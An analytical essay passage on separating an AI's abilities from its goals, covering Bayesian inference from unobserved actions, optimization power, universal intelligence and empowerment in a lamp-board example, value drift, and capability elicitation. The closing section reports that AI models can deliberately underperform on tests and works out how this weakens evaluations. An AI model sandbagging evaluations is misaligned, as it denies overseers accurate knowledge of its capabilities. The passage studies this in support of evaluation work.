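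Bayes' rule shows how little. Suppose examiners start with a 50% probability that an AI is capable of both destroying the Moon and leading a revolt, and otherwise assume it can do neither. Let $q$ be the probability that a capable AI would actually do a particular one of these things while they are watching. If an incapable AI never does it, then after seeing nothing happen, the examiners should put the probability that the AI is capable at

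$$\frac{0.5(1-q)}{0.5(1-q) + 0.5} = \frac{1-q}{2-q}$$

The values of $q$ below are made up for illustration, since nobody knows the real ones. If a capable AI would destroy the Moon with probability 0.001, seeing the Moon intact lowers the examiners' probability that the AI is capable from 50% to $0.999/1.999$, or 49.97%. They have learned almost nothing, because they expected to see an intact Moon whether or not the AI was capable. If a capable AI would lead a revolt with probability 0.3, the absence of a revolt lowers the probability from 50% to $0.7/1.7$, or about 41%. This is better evidence because a capable AI would have revolted fairly often, but it is still far from showing that the AI can't lead a revolt.

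Success is much stronger evidence. Suppose an incapable AI has a one-in-a-billion chance of seeming to invent a way to destroy the Moon, perhaps because the examiners missed a human inventor, and a capable AI is a million times as likely to produce the same evidence. Examiners who see that evidence should be almost certain that the AI is capable, even though a capable AI had only a one-in-a-thousand chance of producing it.

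A revolt would be less conclusive, because an incapable AI might set one off by following a handbook or by finding a crowd that was ready to riot anyway. If the chance of that were 5%, a revolt would raise the probability that the AI was capable from 50% to about 86%. The absence of a revolt would lower it to 42% instead of 41%.

The criterion can confirm an ability far more easily than it can rule one out. A single success may be enough to confirm it. But if examiners think an AI is 50% likely to have the ability, watching it do nothing would lower that estimate to 5% only if they had chosen something that a capable AI would do about 95% of the time. A capable AI would be far less likely than that to destroy the Moon, and most would probably be less likely than that to revolt.

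Watching for longer helps only if the AI might change its mind. If a capable AI had an independent 30% chance of revolting each year, nine years without a revolt would lower the probability that it was capable from 50% to below 5%. If it instead had a 0.1% chance of destroying the Moon each year, the same drop would take about 2,900 years. But an AI probably doesn't choose its goals anew each year. If the 0.1% means that one capable AI in a thousand wants to destroy the Moon and the other 999 never will, the probability would stay at 49.97% even if the examiners watched for a million years.

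## Measuring what a system can do apart from what it wants

An AI that doesn't destroy the Moon may be unable to, or it may not want to. Examiners could tell which if they had a measure of capacity that didn't depend on the AI's goals. Researchers have proposed several mathematical measures of what an agent can do. A very small imaginary world can show how three of them deal with goals.

The world is a board of ten lamps. Each lamp is on or off, so there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible patterns. If nobody touches the switches, a random process sets the lamps each morning, and every pattern is equally likely. An AI can work the switches.

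### Optimization power

Yudkowsky's 2008 post *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes measuring how small a target a system hits. The calculation starts from the system's preference ordering, which ranks every outcome from best to worst. If the system reaches outcome $x$, its optimization power is

$$-\log_2 \frac{\text{number of outcomes ranked at least as high as } x}{\text{number of possible outcomes}}$$

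The result is in bits, and each extra bit means that the target is half the size.

Suppose the AI's favourite pattern has all ten lamps on, and it produces that pattern. Only one outcome in 1,024 is as good, so it scores $-\log_2(1/1{,}024)$, or 10 bits. Now suppose the AI turns on all ten lamps but ranks that pattern 512th. Half of the outcomes are at least as good, so it scores 1 bit. The AI pressed the same switches in both cases, so examiners can't calculate its optimization power until they know what it wants.

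Examiners also can't choose the ordering after seeing the result, because any pattern scores 10 bits for an AI that wanted exactly that pattern. Yudkowsky's solution is to treat the goal as a hypothesis that has to shorten the description of what happens by more bits than it takes to state. It takes 10 bits to pick out one of 1,024 patterns. If the AI produces an irregular pattern once, the hypothesis that it wanted that pattern saves 10 bits but takes 10 bits to state, so examiners gain nothing. If the AI produces the same pattern five mornings in a row, the hypothesis saves 50 bits and still takes only 10 to state.

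A jammed board would also show the same pattern every morning, so examiners should interfere, for example by swapping the wires behind two of the switches. If the AI then presses different switches and still gets its pattern, a goal is a much better explanation than a jam.

This method can uncover a goal the AI is pursuing, but it doesn't show what the AI could do toward a goal it lacks. Suppose an AI could destroy the Moon but wants to keep it. The Moon would almost certainly have survived anyway, so leaving it there scores about 0 bits. An AI that wanted to keep the Moon and had no way to harm it would get the same score.

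The score also depends on what would have happened by default. *How to measure optimisation power* objects that Yudkowsky's definition isn't fully rigorous, because it isn't clear what counts as a random try. A later review, *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, addresses this by specifying a default distribution, which is the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing or takes some standard action. For example, if each lamp normally came on nine mornings out of ten, all ten would be on by default about 35% of the time, and turning them all on would score 1.5 bits instead of 10.

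One early commenter on Yudkowsky's post pointed out that wealth and power also let people bring about unlikely things. A rich man who knows nothing about wiring could get the pattern he wants by hiring an electrician. Another noted that the measure ignores the number of attempts, so an AI that tried patterns until it hit the right one would score the same 10 bits as an AI that had worked out the wiring.

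These complaints count against using optimization power as a measure of thinking, but Yudkowsky didn't propose it as one. He defined intelligence as "efficient cross-domain optimization", which also requires the system to use resources efficiently and to succeed in many fields.

### Universal intelligence

In *Universal Intelligence*, Legg and Hutter (2007) give an agent a goal so that they don't have to discover the one it has. They informally define intelligence as an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. Since the agents they want to test may not understand language, they communicate the goal through a reward, much as people train dogs with treats. The reward is a number the agent receives, based on how well it is doing.

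Their formal measure is

$$\Upsilon(\pi) = \sum_{\mu \in E} 2^{-K(\mu)}\, V^{\pi}_{\mu}$$

where the symbols mean:

- $\pi$ is the agent, a rule that gives the probability of each next action from everything that has happened so far.
- $\mu$ is an environment, a rule that gives the probability of each observation and reward the agent receives next.
- $E$ is the set of all environments that a computer could simulate and whose rewards never add up to more than 1.
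- $K(\mu)$ is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.
- $V^{\pi}_{\mu}$ is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment.
- $\Upsilon(\pi)$ (upsilon) is the agent's universal intelligence.

The factor $2^{-K(\mu)}$ halves an environment's weight for every extra bit in its description. Legg and Hutter chose it to reward agents for using Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the evidence.

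Suppose there are only three environments, each a version of the lamp board. Each has a display showing the pattern that will earn a reward of 1, and the agent has one try. The winning pattern is all on in the first environment, all off in the second and something irregular in the third. Suppose also that the first two environments each take 5 bits to describe and the third takes 12. (Real descriptions would be much longer.) The weights are then 1/32, 1/32 and 1/4,096.

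| Agent | Expected reward in each environment | Score |
|---|---|---|
| AI that pursues the reward | 1 | 0.0627 |
| Program that sets the switches at random | 1/1,024 | 0.00006 |
| AI that can make any pattern but always makes its own favourite | 0 | 0 |

The last AI understands the board as well as the first, but it scores less than a program that presses switches at random. In the full set of environments, some would happen to reward its favourite pattern, so its score wouldn't be exactly zero, but it would still be far below its ability. Legg and Hutter describe the random agent as the least intelligent, apart from agents "actively trying to perform badly", but an agent that doesn't care about the reward can do just as badly without trying to.

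They accept that an agent might be intelligent without having any objective or wanting to affect its environment, but say its intelligence would then be "unobservable" and have no practical consequence. The first claim is roughly the problem that the untouched Moon raises. The second is too strong, because an unused ability can still matter. An army that has never fired its missiles affects what neighbouring countries do, and it might fire them next year.

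Averaging over many environments helps separate ability from luck. In one of Legg and Hutter's examples, a man lays twenty $10 notes on a table and asks "Yes or No?" about each in turn. A player who answers "Yes" gets the note. By the thirteenth note, an intelligent player will be answering "Yes" every time, but the man secretly plans to shoot anyone who answers "Yes" to that one. A player not intelligent enough to notice the pattern might answer "No" and survive. This player does better in this environment but would do worse across a large number of them.

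#### The choice of reference machine

The length of an environment's shortest description depends on the computer that reads it, which Legg and Hutter call the reference machine. With the weights above, an agent that always turns all the lamps on scores 1/32 and one that always makes the irregular pattern scores 1/4,096, so the first agent looks 128 times as intelligent. But a different machine might have the irregular pattern built in, so that the third environment takes only 2 bits to describe and the first environment takes 12. The second agent would then score 1/4 and the first 1/4,096, making the second look 1,024 times as intelligent.

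Switching from one reference machine to another can change an environment's complexity by at most the length of the program that lets one machine imitate the other. A few extra bits hardly matter in a description millions of bits long, but complexity is an exponent in the formula for intelligence, so a difference of 20 bits changes an environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

Legg and Hutter admit that the choice of reference machine can change which of two agents counts as more intelligent. They expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, as long as the machine was simple. Hibbard (2008) showed that the measure is biased unless one restricts which machines are allowed. Hutter later became much more critical, and in *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) call universal intelligence "entirely subjective" and show that an unlucky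 choice of machine can make AIXI, the theoretical agent designed to get the highest possible score, behave terribly.

One possible fix is to allow only machines that some standard machine can imitate with a short program. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) points out that somebody would then have to choose the standard machine.

The weighting also heavily favours simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) notes that almost all environments have a complexity of more than 100 bits, yet an agent's score depends almost entirely on the rest. Describing a mine with 2,000 dissatisfied workers would surely take far more than 100 bits, so the ability to lead their revolt would add almost nothing to an AI's universal intelligence.

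Finally, no program can calculate $K(\mu)$ for every environment. Examiners could approximate the score by testing an agent on a sample of environments, but they would still need an agent that wanted the reward.

### Empowerment

In 2005, Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed empowerment, a measure that leaves out goals altogether. *Empowerment* (2013), an introduction to the idea, defines it as the channel capacity between an agent's actions and what its sensors register later. In communication theory, channel capacity is the most information that a line can reliably carry. Here the agent is at both ends of the line, sending information by acting and receiving it by observing what happens.

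In symbols, empowerment is

$$\mathfrak{E} = \max_{p(a)}\,\big[H(S) - H(S \mid A)\big]$$

Here $A$ is the agent's action and $S$ is what it observes afterwards. $H(S)$ is the uncertainty about the observation, in bits, for someone who doesn't know which action the agent took. $H(S \mid A)$ is the uncertainty that remains once they know the action. The difference measures how much the action determines the observation, and "max" means choosing the action probabilities, $p(a)$, that make this difference as large as possible.

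Suppose the AI can work only four of the ten switches and the other six lamps stay off. It can make 16 patterns, and its action determines which one appears, so its empowerment is $\log_2 16$, or 4 bits. This is true whether it prefers light, prefers darkness or has no interest in lamps. If it learns to work four more switches, it can make 256 patterns, and its empowerment rises to 8 bits.

A system can't raise its empowerment just by being random or chaotic. Suppose the AI controls four lamps and the other six flicker at random. The board can now show all 1,024 patterns, so $H(S)$ can be as high as 10 bits. But someone who knows which switches the AI pressed is still uncertain about the six flickering lamps, so $H(S \mid A)$ is 6 bits, and the difference is still 4 bits. If all ten lamps flickered whatever the AI did, both terms would be 10 bits and the AI's empowerment would be zero.

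Taking the maximum separates capacity from disposition. *Empowerment for Continuous Agent-Environment Systems* (2012) gives the example of an agent with 100 actions that all have the same effect, so its empowerment is zero. If one action comes to have a different effect, the agent can choose between two outcomes, and its empowerment rises to 1 bit. An agent that picked among the 100 actions at random would take the unusual one only 1% of the time, so its actions would carry just 0.08 bits. Its empowerment would still be 1 bit, because it could take the unusual action half the time.

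*Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation* (2014) describes this as measuring what the agent may change, "but not necessarily" what it does change. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) similarly treats the best set of probabilities as a way to score a situation, not as a prediction of how anyone will behave.

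In the lamp world, an AI's empowerment also equals the most optimization power it could be sure of exerting under any goal, which is close to what "capacity" should mean. Suppose the AI controls four lamps, the other six are random, and it cares only about having its own four on. Then 64 of the 1,024 patterns tie for first place, and it can always reach one of them. That scores $-\log_2(64/1{,}024)$, or 4 bits, the same as its empowerment. No other preference ordering would let it guarantee more.

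#### What empowerment leaves out

Empowerment measures how many outcomes an agent can choose between and ignores how much they matter. An AI with a button that destroys the Moon can choose between two outcomes, so the button gives it 1 bit, while eight lamps that it can switch on and off separately give it 8 bits. Examiners could count different arrangements of the Moon's debris as separate outcomes, but this wouldn't raise the button's score unless the AI could control where the pieces went. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) notes that empowerment depends on how far ahead one looks and how finely one distinguishes outcomes. Somebody has to decide which differences are important for the Moon to count for more than a few lamps, and that decision depends on their preferences.

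Influence counts toward empowerment only if the agent can observe it, according to *Experimental Evidence that Empowerment May Drive Exploration in Sparse-Reward Environments* (2021). If an AI writes a paper that changes biology but never learns that it did, the change adds nothing to the AI's empowerment, though it would still count as an effect under the criterion.

The most serious problem for a test of thinking is invention. Suppose an AI can type 1,000 characters, choosing each from 50, and can see the result on a screen. If every possible text counts as a separate action, the AI's empowerment is $1{,}000 \times \log_2 50$, or about 5,600 bits. A toddler at the same keyboard has the same empowerment, because both are physically able to type every possible text, including one that might explain how to build a much better battery.

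Examiners could instead count only the texts that the AI already knows how to choose for their effects. The toddler's score then falls to almost nothing, as it should. But the AI also gets no credit for the battery, even if it could invent it with a month's work. Neither way of counting measures how good a system is at creating new knowledge, which means turning texts it could only have typed by accident into texts it can type on purpose.

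Examiners could measure the AI's empowerment, give it a month, and measure again. In the lamp world, a rise from 4 bits to 8 would show that it had learned something. But if its empowerment stayed at 4 bits, examiners couldn't tell whether it was unable to learn about the other switches or had no reason to.

### Whether ability and goals can come apart

Even a perfect measure of an AI's present capacity might not predict what it could do after a great deal of learning, because learning might change its goals. Benson-Tilsen, who argued that a mind needs new understanding to have large effects, has also asked whether new understanding must bring new agency or new values with it, and he gives several reasons to think it does. He uses "values" very loosely, to include almost any way in which part of a mind controls other parts or the world.

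One reason is that new understanding steers the rest of the mind. The parts that use an idea mostly don't understand it, so they have to rely on the predictions and plans that come from it, and they can't easily check that these are neutral. A company director who can't read a balance sheet relies on her accountant in a similar way. She could learn accounting and check his work, but that would take years, and there may be several defensible ways to do the accounts.

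Applying understanding also takes agency. A computer can run a detailed simulation of a coffee cup, but the simulation alone doesn't enable anyone to pick up the cup, describe it or learn more about it. Something has to connect the simulation to those abilities and work out what it implies in new situations. Benson-Tilsen (writing as tsvibt, 2023) argues that if a mind gains understanding faster than its existing agency can absorb it, the understanding has to come with its own agency. He summarises this as "Agency comes along with novelty", and adds that the agency arrives without warning.

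His third reason is that new understanding changes the terms a mind uses to state its values. Suppose the AI wants all ten lamps on. It then discovers that some lamps that look steady flicker 100 times a second and are dark half the time. If each lamp can be off, flickering or steady, there are $3^{10}$, or 59,049, patterns. The AI's old preference ordering covers only the 1,024 on-off patterns and doesn't settle whether a flickering lamp counts as on. *‘Theories of Values’ and ‘Theories of Agents’* makes the same point, that an agent whose preferences depend on its old concepts has to rework them when its concepts change.

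#### Value drift or conflict

Benson-Tilsen concludes that a mind that gains a lot of new understanding must either integrate it fully, which shifts the mind's values, or keep it separate, in which case the understanding comes with a second agency that conflicts with the mind's own. For example, a man who inherits a farm and knows nothing about farming can learn to farm, and may end up caring more about the soil than about the money he had hoped to make. Or he can leave everything to a manager who understands the farm and has her own plans for it.

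He isn't certain that the dilemma is unavoidable, and asks why a mind couldn't keep its old goals and use new understanding only when the consequences had a clear meaning in its old terms. The lamp AI could do this by keeping every lamp either off or steady. Its goal would stay exactly the same, but it could use only 1,024 of the 59,049 patterns, or 1.7%. So this kind of caution can greatly limit what a mind can do. He also allows that someone who thinks of an idea and fits it into her own thinking has roughly the same agency before and after.

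His loose use of "values" weakens the first two arguments. A thermometer on the kitchen window controls whether people put on a coat, but it doesn't give them a new goal. The argument about steering shows that new understanding brings new control of this kind, but not that the mind will steer towards a different outcome. The argument about agency also needs a further step, because a mind could apply new understanding by using more of the agency it already has. The argument about concepts is the strongest of the three because it applies directly to preference orderings. It is also consistent with the orthogonality thesis, since any goal could be compatible with any level of intelligence even if goals tend to change as a mind learns.

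Some of Benson-Tilsen's own examples suggest that a goal can survive a lot of learning. In the 2023 essay he points out we can expect Kasparov to win a chess game even though his understanding of the position keeps changing. If a mind fundamentally wanted only one thing, it would use whatever it learned to get it. He also thinks he could decide never to torture anyone pointlessly and keep to that decision however much he changed in other ways.

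#### Values throughout the mind

His later essay *Ah Motiva 2* (2025) gives a different reason to doubt that one can measure ability and goals separately. He argues that a human value isn't a single item in the mind that someone could remove or replace. A friendship, for example, consists partly of recognising your friend in the street, remembering what you have done together and having skills that work better in your friend's company. If you lost all knowledge of your friend, it's hard to see what would remain of the friendship. If values and knowledge overlap like this, examiners can't change what a mind knows without changing its values.

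He makes this claim only about people as they are now. When he considers whether a more cleanly designed mind could keep its values apart from its abilities, he answers "Maybe!" He does think any value depends on being able to refer to the thing valued, so a mind that knew nothing about blueberries couldn't want them. That seems right, but it's a much weaker kind of dependence, since two people can know equally well what blueberries are even if only one likes eating them.

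The essay also describes valuing a process as a way out of the dilemma. People who want a parliament to make their decisions don't need to know in advance what it will have to decide, so their value can extend to technologies that nobody has thought of yet. But a parliament that couldn't understand a powerful new technology might lose control to people who could. Yudkowsky's measure is also hard to apply to this kind of value, because examiners need a preference ordering before they can calculate anything, and they could write down the parliament's ordering only by watching what it decided.

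#### Designing a mind that keeps them apart

*We are confused about agency* criticises the slogan in its title, which is popular among mathematical AI safety researchers. The post argues that statistics, economics, game theory and several other fields already share powerful concepts for describing agents. Its author is about 65% confident that "confused" is the wrong description of what people know.

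In the discussion below the post, the author doubts there is a clean general answer to what determines a mind's effects, but doesn't think engineers need one. It is often easier to design something that works predictably than to check whether an arbitrary thing works. For example, programmers can write programs they can verify, even though they can't verify every program someone hands them. Similarly, engineers might be able to build an AI that keeps its goals separate from its growing knowledge, even if most possible minds don't.

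Benson-Tilsen replies that the designers would still need to understand agency quite well to know which parts of a mind will last. He argues in *An important thing that the AI alignment field never understood* that a highly capable mind has a source of new knowledge that changes it deeply, and that its strong pursuit of goals acts on everything inside it, so nothing in it lasts unless it has to.

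Neither of them has a working example of such a mind, so they disagree mostly about how hard it would be to build one. For a test of thinking, the length of the task may matter more. A mind's values might change over ten years, but they probably won't change much during an afternoon spent on a proof, so examiners can sensibly ask what a system could do that afternoon if it pursued a goal they had picked. The question's meaning is less clear for a project that takes decades and transforms how the mind thinks, because the mind might drop the goal halfway through. Unfortunately, the knowledge with the largest effects often comes from projects like that. Deutsch would probably see less of a problem, since he thinks that choosing motivations is part of thinking.

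### Drawing out full ability

Evaluators of real AI models mostly give them tasks and count the successes. To get closer to measuring a model's full ability, they try different instructions, show it worked examples, and give it better tools or more attempts. They may also train it further on similar tasks. This further training is a practical version of Legg and Hutter's approach, because it rewards the model for doing what the evaluators want.

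Unless the model guessed luckily, an evaluator's best result is a lower bound on what the model can do. Epoch would have underestimated GPT-6 Astra on the Erdős problems if it had stopped after the first round, and nobody knows how many the model would solve with ten times the money.

Training can also give a model a new ability. If 20 examples raise its success rate from 10% to 80%, it probably already had most of the ability and needed to learn what the evaluators were asking for. If it needs a million examples, the training probably supplied much of the ability. There is no sharp line between these cases. The distinction matters under the criterion because knowledge a model simply received from its trainers isn't new to it.

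Evaluators also must recognise success before they can reward it. They can train a model to write proofs because a proof checker such as Lean can verify them. Training a model to produce good theories of quantum gravity would be much harder, since physicists can't yet say which theory is right. The methods for drawing out ability therefore work worst for some of the discoveries that would count most.

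AI models can also deliberately underperform on tests, as researchers at OpenAI and Apollo Research reported in 2025. This makes a poor result much less informative. If a capable model that tries would pass a test 95% of the time, a failure normally lowers the estimated chance that a model is capable from 50% to about 5%. But if there is a 30% chance that a capable model would hold back, the same failure lowers the estimate only to 25%.

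Further training might make a capable model less likely to hold back. To judge how strongly a later failure indicates inability, examiners would still need to estimate how likely the model was to hold back, which would require knowing something about what it wants.
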